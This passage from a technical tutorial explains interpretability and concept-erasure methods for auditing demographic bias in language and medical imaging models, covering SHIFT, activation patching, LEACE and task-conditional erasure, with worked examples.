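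### Estimating the effect of every feature

Ablation is less prone to this problem because a dictionary feature is already at zero on most tokens. It can still miss reliance on an attribute if later layers recover the same information from another feature. It is also slow: if 50 features are active on each token, testing each one at each token of a 1,000-token record takes 50,000 runs. Researchers therefore estimate the effects first and run exact ablations only on the features that seem to matter.

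The estimate starts from an output $m$, such as the logit for "Yes" minus the logit for "No". A logit is the raw score that a model converts into a probability, and for two possible answers this difference is the logarithm of the odds of "Yes". The activation vector is the sum of the dictionary's reconstruction and an error $\varepsilon$:

$$h = b + \sum_j z_j d_j + \varepsilon$$

Raising feature $j$ by a small amount $\delta$ moves $h$ by $\delta d_j$. By the chain rule, the output therefore changes at the rate

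$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_j} = \nabla_h m \cdot d_j$$

The gradient $\nabla_h m$ lists how fast the output rises with each neuron. Its product with $d_j$ gives the rate along the feature's direction. If that rate stays the same all the way down to zero, removing the feature lowers the output by its strength times the rate. Adding this up over every token $t$ gives the estimated effect of the feature on the record:

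$$E_j = \sum_t \left[m(x) - m(x \mid z_{tj}=0)\right] \approx \sum_t z_{tj}\left(\nabla_{h_t} m \cdot d_j\right)$$

One forward run of the model gives all the strengths and one backward run gives all the gradients, so the auditor gets an estimate for every feature at once.

For example, take the public-insurance feature from the toy dictionary, which adds (0, 0.6, 0.8) to three neurons for each unit of strength, and let the gradient be (0.1, 0.04, 0.02). Each unit of the feature then adds 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.04 logits. If the feature is active on two tokens of a readmission record, with strengths of 2.0 and 1.5, its estimated effect is

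$$2.0 \times 0.04 + 1.5 \times 0.04 = 0.14 \text{ logits}$$

A patient with a 20% risk has a logit of ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.386. Removing the feature lowers the logit to −1.526, which is a risk of about 17.9%. The same drop of 0.14 logits would lower a 50% risk to about 46.5%, so auditors should compare effects in logits and convert them to probabilities only for particular patients.

The estimate fails when the rate changes on the way to zero. Suppose a feature adds 0.14 logits for each unit up to a strength of 1 and nothing beyond that. At a strength of 2 the gradient is zero, so the estimate is zero, although removing the feature would lower the output by 0.14. A slower method, integrated gradients, averages the rate over several strengths between zero and the actual one:

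$$E_j \approx z_j \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_j}\right|_{z = \frac{k}{N}z_j}$$

With $N$ = 10, half of the sampled strengths (0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8) are below 1. The average rate is 0.07, and multiplying it by 2 gives the correct answer, 0.14.

### From features to circuits

An effect estimate doesn't show how information reaches a feature or where it goes next. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced a way to trace these routes with dictionary features in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They train or download dictionaries for many parts of a model, then treat each feature and each dictionary's reconstruction error as a node. Including the errors ensures that the nodes add up to the model's real activations. In the small language model Pythia-70M, these errors made up 1–15% of the variance.

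The method first scores every node with one of the two estimates above and keeps those whose average effect exceeds a threshold. Marks and colleagues checked the estimates against exact interventions. The simpler estimate was accurate in most of the model but too low in the earliest layers, where integrated gradients did much better.

Next, the method scores the connections, called edges. For an upstream feature $u$ and a downstream feature $v$, the part of $u$'s effect that passes through $v$ is approximately

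$$u \cdot \frac{\partial v}{\partial u} \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

Suppose a missed-appointments feature has a strength of 2, each unit of it raises the public-insurance feature by 0.5, and each unit of that feature raises the readmission score by 0.04 logits. The edge between the two features then contributes 2 × 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.04 logits to the score. If 0.3 of the 0.5 passes through an intermediate feature that has its own edges, the method subtracts that part, leaving 2 × 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.016 logits for the direct edge. A second threshold removes the weak edges, and the remaining nodes and edges form the circuit.

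To test whether a circuit $C$ accounts for a behaviour, the researchers set everything outside it to its average value and compute

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(M)$ is the output of the full model and $m(\varnothing)$ the output when every node is at its average. A score of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full effect.

Marks and colleagues tried this on a grammar task, choosing a singular or plural verb. About 100 nodes explained most of the behaviour in Pythia-70M, and about 500 did in Gemma 2 2B. Explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons in Pythia-70M and about 50,000 in Gemma 2 2B. The comparison favours the dictionaries in two ways. First, a single error node can contain as much information as a whole activation vector, and removing the error nodes from the residual stream badly damaged the circuits. Second, Marks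 and colleagues counted individual dimensions of the residual stream and attention outputs as neurons. Arora and colleagues used only MLP neurons and found no such gap.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues then used a circuit to repair a biased classifier. They had trained the classifier to tell professors from nurses using Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. In the training set, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the labels as well as profession did. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

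The researchers used a linear classifier on a language model's activations. They found the circuit behind its answers (67 features in Pythia-70M and 46 in Gemma 2 2B) and inspected every feature by hand. They judged 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features irrelevant to profession and set them to zero. For example, they removed a feature that responded to female-related words and promoted "husband" and "née", but kept one that responded to "RN" and "nurse". They call this procedure SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). They then retrained the classifier on the same biased biographies with the removed features still at zero.

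The table gives accuracies in percent on the balanced test set. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender instead of their profession, so 50 means no dependence on gender. The worst group is the combination of gender and profession that the classifier got wrong most often.

| | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
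|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random features removed | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Neurons removed using balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
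| Features removed using balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

With retraining, SHIFT nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data. Removing random features had no effect, so the choice of features mattered. In Pythia, features chosen by humans worked at least as well as features chosen automatically using the balanced labels. In Gemma, removing the features also made the classifier worse at recognising professions, and retraining reversed the damage.

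The concept bottleneck is the strongest simple alternative. It measures how similar each biography is to 20 keywords, such as "hospital" and "tenure", and classifies it from those similarities alone. In Gemma it reached 90.2% accuracy without any dictionary. The comparison with neurons is one-sided because people couldn't interpret neurons well enough to choose which to remove. Raters scored the interpretability of the most influential neurons in this task at 36 out of 100, compared with 81.5 for the most influential features. The original Gemma classifier makes the problem look unusually severe because the researchers deliberately chose the layer at which it generalised worst.

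The main criticism is that the task can be solved without dictionaries, by deleting gendered words. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, repeated the Pythia experiment but removed only the ten features closest to the input, which mostly detect individual words. Accuracy reached 85.6%, close to the 88.5% from removing all 55 features. When the researchers instead deleted pronouns and gendered titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies and trained a classifier on an early layer, its accuracy was 93.7% overall and 89.2% for the worst group.

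Unlike insurance status in the readmission example, gender is an easy target in these biographies because a handful of words state it. According to the post, SHIFT is a reasonable method, but Bias in Bios is not a good test of it. The post also cites later promising results on harder datasets, though still in fairly artificial settings, from Karvonen and colleagues, Casademunt and colleagues, and the benchmark SAEBench.

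### Copying activations from one prompt to another

Activation patching needs no dictionary. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) used it in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* to find where the open language model OLMo-7B represents a patient's gender. In the model's descriptions of typical patients, 94% of those with multiple sclerosis and 98% of those with sarcoidosis were female. The true figures are about 76% and 64%.

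They ran the model on "The patient is Male" and saved the MLP output at the word "Male" in each layer. They then asked for a patient with one of the diseases and replaced the MLP output at one token in one layer with the saved one. For each position and layer they computed a rewrite score:

$$\frac{p_* - p}{1 - p}$$

where $p$ and $p_*$ are the probabilities of the word "Male" before and after the replacement. If the probability rises from 5% to 62%, the score is 0.57/0.95 = 0.6, meaning that the patch closed 60% of the gap to certainty.

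The highest scores came from layer 18, at the last token of the disease's name. But copying the activation unchanged did not switch the patients' gender. The researchers had to multiply it by at least two, after which every description was of a man. Scaling it this much takes the model outside its normal range, so this result alone doesn't show that the model normally uses layer 18 to determine a patient's gender.

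A second experiment is more convincing. OLMo-7B made only 8% of its colon cancer patients female. When the researchers replaced the activation at the disease's name with one from "preeclampsia", a complication of pregnancy, the share rose to 96%, without any need to multiply the activation. The replacement came from another disease, not from a sentence that stated the gender, so the activation for a diagnosis can evidently contain gender information that the model uses.

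Race was harder to locate than gender. Patching had an effect in layer 4 and in layers 18 to 20, but patching a single layer changed the patient's race less reliably than it had changed gender. Patching eleven neighbouring layers together worked better, which suggests that the information about race is spread across layers. The published version of the paper, which covers three open models, also reports that gender is localised and race is more distributed. An auditor who ablates a single race feature may therefore leave much of the signal in place.

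Ahsan and colleagues also tested whether the patched information affects a clinical judgement. They took 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety, removed the gendered words, and asked the model whether each patient was at risk of depression. Across four versions of the question, patching in "Female" instead of "Male" raised the share of "at risk" answers by an average of 3.5 percentage points. Patching in "Black" instead of "White" raised it by an average of 8.25 points, though this figure varied considerably between versions.

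When the researchers wrote the demographic into a prompt, the differences were 3.6 points for gender and 4.3 for race. The agreement on gender suggests that the patch works much like a written description. The patch's larger effect for race could come from a bias that explicit wording hides, as the researchers suspected it might, or from doubling the patched activations. Repeating the test at normal strength would help distinguish these explanations.

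### Neurons that promote racial terms

In *Race, Ethnicity and Their Implication on Bias in Large Language Models*, Hu, Li and Gao (January 2026) looked for individual MLP neurons related to race in Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained a linear probe for race on each model's last layer and searched the final four layers for neurons whose output pointed in the same direction as the probe. From the 20 closest matches for each group, they kept those that made words related to the group more likely.

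Some of the probes used clinical sentences that named a patient's race, and others used sentences that only implied it, for example by mentioning a Spanish interpreter. Explicit mentions led to neurons for words such as "Asian" and "African", while indirect mentions led to neurons for countries and languages. For White patients, the neurons found through indirect mentions promoted "Russia" and "Moscow", because Russian was the most common language recorded for White patients in the data. One Qwen neuron found through explicit mentions of Black patients promoted "racist", "Harlem" and "segregation".

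To test the neurons, Hu and colleagues asked the models to guess patients' race from sentences with only indirect cues. Llama called 395 of 537 White patients Asian. The researchers then forced the selected neurons to strongly negative values, multiplying positive activations by −5 and negative ones by 5. Changing the neurons found through explicit mentions of race eliminated each model's most common error. The correct race replaced it for all of the affected patients in Qwen, about 80% in Llama and 75% in Mistral. Changing the neurons found through indirect cues worked less well, even in Llama, where those for Asian patients were more active than the ones found through explicit mentions. A neuron's activity was therefore a poor guide to its influence.

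The correction rates are less impressive than they look. The main errors involved only 27 patients for Qwen and 16 for Mistral. The tests also covered only patients the models had misclassified, so they could not show whether suppressing "Asian" neurons makes the models misclassify Asian patients they had previously got right. And because the method selects neurons that promote racial terms, those neurons would be expected to affect which racial term the model writes, but they may have no effect on a diagnosis or a decision about pain relief.

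When Llama wrongly called White patients Asian, its explicit "Asian" neurons had an average activation of −0.59, so on average they were already making that answer less likely. Multiplying their activations by five corrected most of the errors, but these neurons as a group can't have caused them. Setting the activations to zero would be a better test of what the neurons contributed and, judging by their average activation, might have made the errors slightly worse.

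## Removing the attribute with concept erasure

Suppressing one feature or a few neurons can leave much of the information about an attribute in place, especially when the model spreads it over many directions, as language models seem to do with race. Concept erasure doesn't search for individual features. It uses activation vectors from patients whose attribute is on record to compute a transformation that stops a class of classifiers from recovering the attribute. This gives the auditor a guarantee about those classifiers that a feature search can't provide, but it doesn't show which cues carried the information.

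Erasure can also test how much the model relies on the attribute. The auditor passes the transformed activations to the rest of the model and measures how much the predictions change, though part of the change may come from clinical information that erasure removed along with the attribute.

### Removing one direction after another

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a method called iterative nullspace projection. It trains a linear probe for the attribute, with weights $w$, and removes from every activation vector the part that the probe uses:

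$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

The probe now gives everyone the same score, because $w \cdot h'$ is always zero. Other directions may still encode the attribute, so the method trains a new probe on the altered vectors, removes its direction too, and repeats this until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common group.

On a set of word embeddings, 35 rounds reduced a linear gender classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49.3%. The researchers also tried the method on Bias in Bios, the biographies described earlier, this time with all 28 professions. They ran 300 rounds on embeddings from the language model BERT, which could remove up to 300 of the 768 dimensions. Accuracy at predicting a person's profession fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. The typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier chose the right profession fell from 18.4 to 9.5 percentage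 points.

Most of those rounds may be unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 rounds with a single projection based on the average vector of each group. The single projection made gender about as hard for a linear classifier to detect and disturbed the relations between other words less.

### LEACE and the equal-means condition

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) also works from group averages, and it comes with a proof. An attribute is *linearly guarded* if no linear classifier can predict it better than a constant guess. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), an attribute is linearly guarded exactly when the average activation vector is the same in both groups.

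Equal averages are enough to stop a linear classifier from beating a constant guess, because every linear score then has the same average in both groups. The usual training losses are convex, so a group's average loss is never lower than the loss at its average score. Giving everyone that score would therefore do at least as well. If the averages differ, a classifier can improve on a constant guess by moving its scores slightly in the direction of the difference.

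For an attribute with two values, the LEACE transformation is

$$h' = h - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta$$

Here $\mu$ is the average vector of all patients and $\delta$ is the difference between the two group averages. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much each neuron varies and how the neurons vary together. The fraction estimates how far a patient lies along $\delta$. Its average differs by exactly 1 between the groups, so subtracting the fraction times $\delta$ from each patient's vector makes the two group averages equal.

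Many other transformations would also make the averages equal. Write the part that a linear transformation subtracts as $B(h-\mu)$, where $B$ is a matrix. To close the gap between the groups, $B$ must satisfy $B\delta = \delta$. LEACE uses the matrix that meets this condition with the smallest average squared change to the activations:

$$B = \frac{\delta\,\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}$$

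An example with four invented patients and two neurons shows where the saving comes from.

| Insurance | Activations before | Activations after |
|---|---|---|
| Public | (8, 7) | (7, 7) |
| Public | (2, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Private | (4, 5) | (5, 5) |
| Private | (2, 3) | (3, 3) |

Before erasure, a linear probe can separate the groups perfectly by subtracting the second neuron from the first, which gives 1 for public insurance and −1 for private. The group averages are (5, 4) and (3, 4), so $\delta$ = (2, 0), and the overall average is (4, 4). The covariance matrix and its inverse are

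$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 5 \\ 5 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The patient at (8, 7) differs from the overall average by (4, 3). The numerator is 2 × (4 − 3) = 2 and the denominator is 4, so LEACE subtracts half of $\delta$, or (1, 0), which moves the patient to (7, 7). The same calculation for the other patients gives the last column, where both groups average (4, 4).

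Setting the first neuron to 4 for everyone would also make the averages equal, but it would move the patients by 4, 2, 0 and 2, an average squared change of 6, whereas LEACE moves each patient by 1. The two neurons tend to rise and fall together, so most of the first neuron's value can be predicted from the second, and LEACE keeps that part.

The guarantee covers only the patients whose data the auditor used to fit the transformation. In a new sample, the group averages will differ a little by chance. He et al. fitted LEACE to embeddings of celebrity photographs for 85 pairs of attributes. On the fitting data, a linear probe for the erased attribute scored an AUC of exactly 0.5 every time, as the mathematics requires, so an auditor who reports that score has only confirmed that the software works. On new photographs, linear probes averaged 0.54 to 0.55, depending on the image model.

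### What nonlinear classifiers can still recover

In the four-patient example, the erased activations still reveal every patient's insurance type. Both publicly insured patients are 3 away from the average of 4 on each neuron, and both privately insured patients are 1 away. A linear classifier can't use this difference, but a classifier that tests whether a neuron's activation is more than 2 away from 4 is right every time.

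This also happens with real data. After the 35 rounds of nullspace projection, a small neural network still recovered the gender associated with a word 85.0% of the time. On the celebrity photographs, nonlinear classifiers still recovered attributes after LEACE, with average AUCs of 0.86 to 0.90.

Researchers have widened the class of classifiers that erasure guards against. Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *KINDER*, list a version of LEACE that covers quadratic classifiers, which could detect the difference in spread between the four patients. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, aim to remove every kind of dependence. Their method relies on a measure called the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which they estimate from $n$ patients as

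$$\frac{1}{n^2}\,\mathrm{trace}(KHLH)$$

The matrix $K$ contains the similarity between each pair of patients' activations, $L$ contains the similarity between their attributes, and $H$ centres both. The result is high when patients with similar activations tend to share the attribute. With a suitable measure of similarity, its true value is zero only if the activations and the attribute are independent. Obliviator trains a series of networks that lower this dependence step by step while keeping the new activations dependent on the original ones and, if available, on the task labels.

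Akbari and colleagues tested Obliviator on the biographies and on two sets of tweets, using BERT embeddings fine-tuned for each task. After erasure with the best earlier methods, a classifier could still predict gender or race with accuracy 12 to 14 percentage points above chance. Obliviator reduced the accuracy of the strongest of several nonlinear classifiers to about chance.

That protection can greatly reduce accuracy. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) compared methods on BERT embeddings of the biographies at the point where gender accuracy was about 56%, close to chance. Obliviator kept profession accuracy at about 61% with profession labels and 56% without them. The paper's own method, published in October 2026, kept it at about 74% without those labels. The linear classifier of Ravfogel and colleagues reached 80.9% on unaltered BERT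 embeddings, so the newer method loses roughly 7 points and Obliviator loses 20 to 25. These differences are approximate because the experiments used different classifiers.

The newer method trains an encoder to compress each activation vector into a code, and a decoder to rebuild the vector from the code and the person's recorded attribute. Since the decoder receives the attribute separately, the code doesn't need to contain it, and a penalty on HSIC discourages dependence between the two. Simai and colleagues prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and the code is fully independent of the attribute, no other independent code could keep more information about the original vector. Training only approximates those conditions. The proof also assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the attribute, which is seldom true in medicine. For example, if publicly insured patients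 are more often ill, information about illness also helps predict a patient's insurance.

The accuracy lost to erasure depends partly on the model. With profession labels, Obliviator reduced accuracy only a little on embeddings from a larger DeepSeek model. Akbari and colleagues take this as a sign that the loss reflects associations a particular model has learned, and not necessarily a link in the world.

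### When the label and the attribute are associated

Ravfogel and colleagues tested how the loss in performance from erasure depends on the data by training classifiers to tell happy tweets from sad ones. Half the tweets were in African American English, which the dataset treats as a marker of race, and half were in Standard American English. They varied how many of the happy tweets were in African American English. The gap in the table is the difference between the two groups of tweets in how often the classifier recognised the true sentiment.

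| Happy tweets in African American English | Accuracy before erasure | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 60% | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

Erasure lowered accuracy by 1 point on balanced data and by 17 points in the most skewed case. Some of the 17-point loss was accuracy the classifier had gained by using race as a cue, since guessing from dialect alone would be right 80% of the time on such data. But accuracy after erasure was 8 points lower than on balanced data, which suggests that erasure also removed some genuine information about sentiment.

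In November 2026, He and colleagues proved that this conflict is unavoidable for linear classifiers. They distinguish two ways of learning a sensitive attribute. *Imputation* means guessing it from the task label, using the association between the two, without seeing any activations. *Conditional leakage* is the additional information the activations give about the attribute among patients with the same label.

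Suppose, with invented figures, that 50% of publicly insured and 30% of privately insured patients return to hospital within 30 days. Readmission alone then gives some information about insurance. If we pick one patient at random from each group, the probability that only the publicly insured patient returns is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, and the probability that only the privately insured patient returns is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The other half of the pairs are ties and count as half right, so the AUC is 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60. As with a mark that is more common in one group's notes, the AUC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the two rates, which He and colleagues call $\beta$ (0.2 here). Any useful prediction of readmission will also give some information about insurance.

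Now suppose an auditor applies LEACE to the activations of the readmission model. Every linear score must then have the same average in both insurance groups. Let the average score be $r_1$ for patients who return and $r_0$ for those who don't, whatever their insurance. The group averages are $0.5r_1 + 0.5r_0$ for public insurance and $0.3r_1 + 0.7r_0$ for private, a difference of $0.2(r_1 - r_0)$. That difference is zero only if $r_1 = r_0$, in which case the score no longer separates patients who return from those who don't. The only alternative is for patients with the same outcome to score differently depending on their insurance:

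| | Doesn't return | Returns | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 × (−0.2) + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.3 |
| Private | 0 | 1 | 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 |

The score is still useful and the group averages match, but publicly insured patients now score 0.2 lower than privately insured patients with the same outcome. A linear probe can therefore predict insurance type within each outcome group. If the hospital uses one threshold for everyone, it will miss more of the publicly insured patients who need help.

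This problem in the activations parallels the one with demographic parity, which even a perfect model fails whenever groups have different rates of illness. More thorough erasure doesn't solve it. He and colleagues prove a similar result for methods that make the activations completely independent of the attribute. If the task and the attribute are associated and the activations still carry information about the task, they must also carry information about the attribute among patients with the same label. Ravfogel and colleagues had noticed in 2020 that gender could be unreadable in a whole dataset but readable among nurses alone, so they trained each round's probe within a single, randomly chosen profession.

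Overall accuracy can hide which patients the model ranks less accurately after erasure. Suppose the readmission model ranks 80% of pairs correctly within each insurance group, the two groups are equally large, and scores follow bell curves of equal width. The formulas of He and colleagues then predict that global erasure lowers the AUC from 0.80 to 0.75 for comparisons between publicly insured patients who return and privately insured patients who don't. The AUC for the reverse comparison rises to 0.84, and the model's overall AUC falls by only about 0.01. On the celebrity photographs, predictions made this way before erasure differed from the measured loss across groups by about 0.003 on average.

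### Erasing within each label group

He and colleagues propose changing what the eraser removes. Their task-conditional LEACE computes the difference between insurance groups separately for patients who return ($\delta_1$) and patients who don't ($\delta_0$), then removes both:

$$h' = h - \Sigma^{1/2} P\, \Sigma^{-1/2}(h - \mu)$$

Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. The matrix $P$ picks out the part that lies along the rescaled $\delta_0$ and $\delta_1$, and $\Sigma^{1/2}$ returns it to the original scale. Replacing $\delta_0$ and $\delta_1$ with the single overall difference $\delta$ gives ordinary LEACE. Fitting the version with two differences requires records of both insurance and readmission, but the hospital can then apply it to new patients without knowing either.

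On the fitting data, patients with the same outcome now have the same average score regardless of insurance. Publicly insured patients still score higher overall, by $0.2(r_1 - r_0)$, because more of them return. Task-conditional erasure preserves differences that follow from the recorded labels, so it also preserves the bias that results if one group's labels are less reliable, for example because its members are more often sent home undiagnosed.

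The main test used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The task was to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and the sensitive attribute was whether the image showed a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. About 88% of images with a tube showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without, so the diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUC of 0.886. The table gives AUCs on new patients for embeddings from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays. The tube AUCs come from the better of a linear and a nonlinear classifier.

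| | Unaltered | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, all images | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube, among images with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE lowered the linear classifier's AUC by 0.176 and task-conditional LEACE lowered it by 0.042, yet both left almost the same leakage among images with the same diagnosis. An auditor who looked only at the third row would wrongly conclude that LEACE reveals nothing beyond the diagnosis, because 0.804 is below 0.886, and that the task-conditional version leaks more. The last row shows that the tube is still fairly easy to detect after either method, mostly by nonlinear classifiers.

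To check the proof without sampling error, He and colleagues also fitted the erasers on the same embeddings in which they then tried to detect the tube. Within the two diagnosis groups, linear classifiers still reached AUCs of 0.564 and 0.530 after LEACE, compared with 0.502 and 0.483 after task-conditional LEACE.

Some erasers make conditional leakage worse. One method for medical embeddings uses each patient's recorded attribute to decide what to subtract. Here it made the tube easier for a neural network to detect among images with the same diagnosis, with an AUC 0.066 to 0.142 higher than on the unaltered embeddings. A transformation that depends on the attribute can reintroduce it into the result. *Oracle LEACE*, a post by EleutherAI, the research group behind LEACE, warns of the same danger in a variant that uses each record's true label.

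The task-conditional method helps more when the association is stronger. In the third of the 85 celebrity-photo pairs with the strongest associations (average $\beta$ of 0.226), it restored about two thirds of the accuracy that LEACE had lost in comparisons across groups. In the third with the weakest associations, it did slightly worse than LEACE. The improvement over all 85 pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The readmission example, with a $\beta$ of 0.2, is in the range where the method helped. The method also requires enough patients in every combination of label and attribute. In the hospital data, one of the two directions had to be estimated from only about 100 images with a tube but no pneumothorax.

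### Age gaps and membership in the training set

*Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* tested how erasure affects fairness and whether it protects privacy in another way, by making it harder to tell whose records a model was trained on. The researchers used LEACE to erase sex, race and age from embeddings of CheXpert images, trained small neural networks to diagnose disease from the edited embeddings, and compared them with networks trained on the original embeddings. They defined underdiagnosis as labelling an image that shows disease "No Finding".

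With embeddings from BiomedCLIP, a model trained on biomedical images and text, the underdiagnosis rate for patients under 40 was 16.7 percentage points higher than for the largest age group before erasure and 5.4 points higher after. With RAD-DINO embeddings, this gap fell from 13.6 to 10.1 points. Average diagnostic AUC dropped by about 0.02 with BiomedCLIP and 0.01 with RAD-DINO. The evidence on race was weaker. The gap between Black and White patients fell from 9.5 to 4.4 points with BiomedCLIP, but the uncertainty range included zero, and the gap barely changed with RAD-DINO.

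With BiomedCLIP, erasure moved the underdiagnosis rate for patients over 80 from 2.7 points below that of the largest group to 3.5 points above it. The proof by He and colleagues suggests an explanation. Erasure that equalises average scores lowers scores in groups with more disease and raises them in groups with less, compared with other patients who have the same diagnosis. If illness becomes more common with age, disease scores would rise for young patients and fall for the oldest. This would also cause more false alarms among healthy young patients, but the audit does not report their false alarm rate. The explanation fits only partly, because the equation applies to linear scores and the diagnostic networks were nonlinear.

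To measure how exposed the training set was, the researchers trained 200 networks, each on a random half of the patients. For each patient, they compared the scores of the 100 networks trained on that patient's images with those of the 100 that weren't. With BiomedCLIP, the AUC for telling members of the training set from non-members was 0.698 before erasure and 0.700 after. With RAD-DINO, it was 0.907 before and 0.913 after. How clearly the embeddings encoded a patient's sex, race or age was also almost unrelated to how exposed that patient was, with all 72 correlations on CheXpert between −0.035 and 0.035.

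Training had much more influence. On RAD-DINO embeddings, a network trained for 30 passes over the data gave a membership AUC of 0.907, while one trained for five passes gave 0.694 and diagnosed disease equally well. A hospital that wants to hide whose images it used should therefore shorten training or use a simpler classifier, and treat fairness as a separate problem.

The fairness results have some weaknesses. They come from three training runs, and the researchers fitted LEACE on all patients, including those in the test set. On a second dataset, the age gaps were already different before erasure. Erasure was also incomplete, since a neural network could still predict sex from the RAD-DINO embeddings with an AUC of 0.994, and age with an AUC of 0.692. For BiomedCLIP, where the age gap narrowed most, the AUC for age fell further, from 0.820 to 0.561.

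### Erasure compared with a feature search

The two methods suit different parts of an audit.

| | Concept erasure | Search for dictionary features |
|---|---|---|
| Labels needed | The attribute, for every patient used in fitting; the task label too for task-conditional erasure | None to train the dictionary; usually the attribute to shortlist features, unless people judge the features by eye |
| Guarantee | For LEACE, no linear classifier can recover the attribute from the fitting data | None |
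| Explanation | A direction without a name | Features with names and example passages |
| Typical failure | Nonlinear classifiers recover the attribute, or task information disappears with it | The dictionary lacks the relevant feature, or its label is wrong |

Erasure is the stronger choice if the attribute is recorded and the auditor wants to limit what a linear model can use. But the auditor can't learn from erasure whether the erased direction represented missed appointments, a wealthy postcode or the illness itself.

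A dictionary can help to name that direction. Because it describes each activation vector as a sum of feature directions $d_j$ and an error, the difference between two group averages splits up in the same way:

$$\delta = \sum_j \left(\bar{z}_j^{\,\text{public}} - \bar{z}_j^{\,\text{private}}\right) d_j + \left(\bar{\varepsilon}^{\,\text{public}} - \bar{\varepsilon}^{\,\text{private}}\right)$$

Here $\bar{z}_j$ is the average strength of feature $j$ in a group and $\bar{\varepsilon}$ is the average error. The features whose averages differ most between groups show what LEACE is subtracting. If most of $\delta$ lies in the error term, the dictionary doesn't capture the signal, so the auditor can erase it without being able to explain it.

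## Telling a demographic shortcut from a real clinical relation

Erasing age from the activations of a glaucoma model usually makes its predictions worse, which could happen for two reasons. The model may be using age as a shortcut, giving older-looking retinas higher scores just because glaucoma is much more common in older people. In that case, it will flag healthy older patients. The signs of age and disease may also overlap. Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, and both glaucoma and ageing change the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, so erasing the signs of age may erase some signs of disease too.

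*Shortcut or Overlap?* (Sharma, November 2026) describes a test that tries to distinguish a shortcut from an overlap, in which ageing and disease look alike in the image. A shortcut works only while age predicts the diagnosis. If every patient with glaucoma is matched with a healthy person of the same age, age no longer helps to predict who is ill, so erasing it should not lower accuracy unless there is an overlap.

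### Erase, match and erase again

The test examines foundation models, which are networks trained on large image collections for use in many tasks. The frozen model turns each image into an activation vector $h$, and a logistic regression predicts the disease from $h$.

The auditor finds a direction for age by subtracting the average vector of patients under 60 from the average vector of patients aged 60 or over. The auditor finds a direction for sex in the same way, makes the two directions perpendicular, and then removes both from every vector with the kind of projection that Ravfogel and colleagues used.

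A new disease classifier, trained on the altered vectors, gives the erasure cost:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{erased}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{original}}$$

A negative number means that erasure lowered accuracy.

Next, the auditor goes through the sick patients in random order and pairs each with a healthy patient of the same sex who is at most two years older or younger and not already paired. The auditor then drops the unpaired patients and repeats the procedure on the rest to get the matched cost $\Delta_M$.

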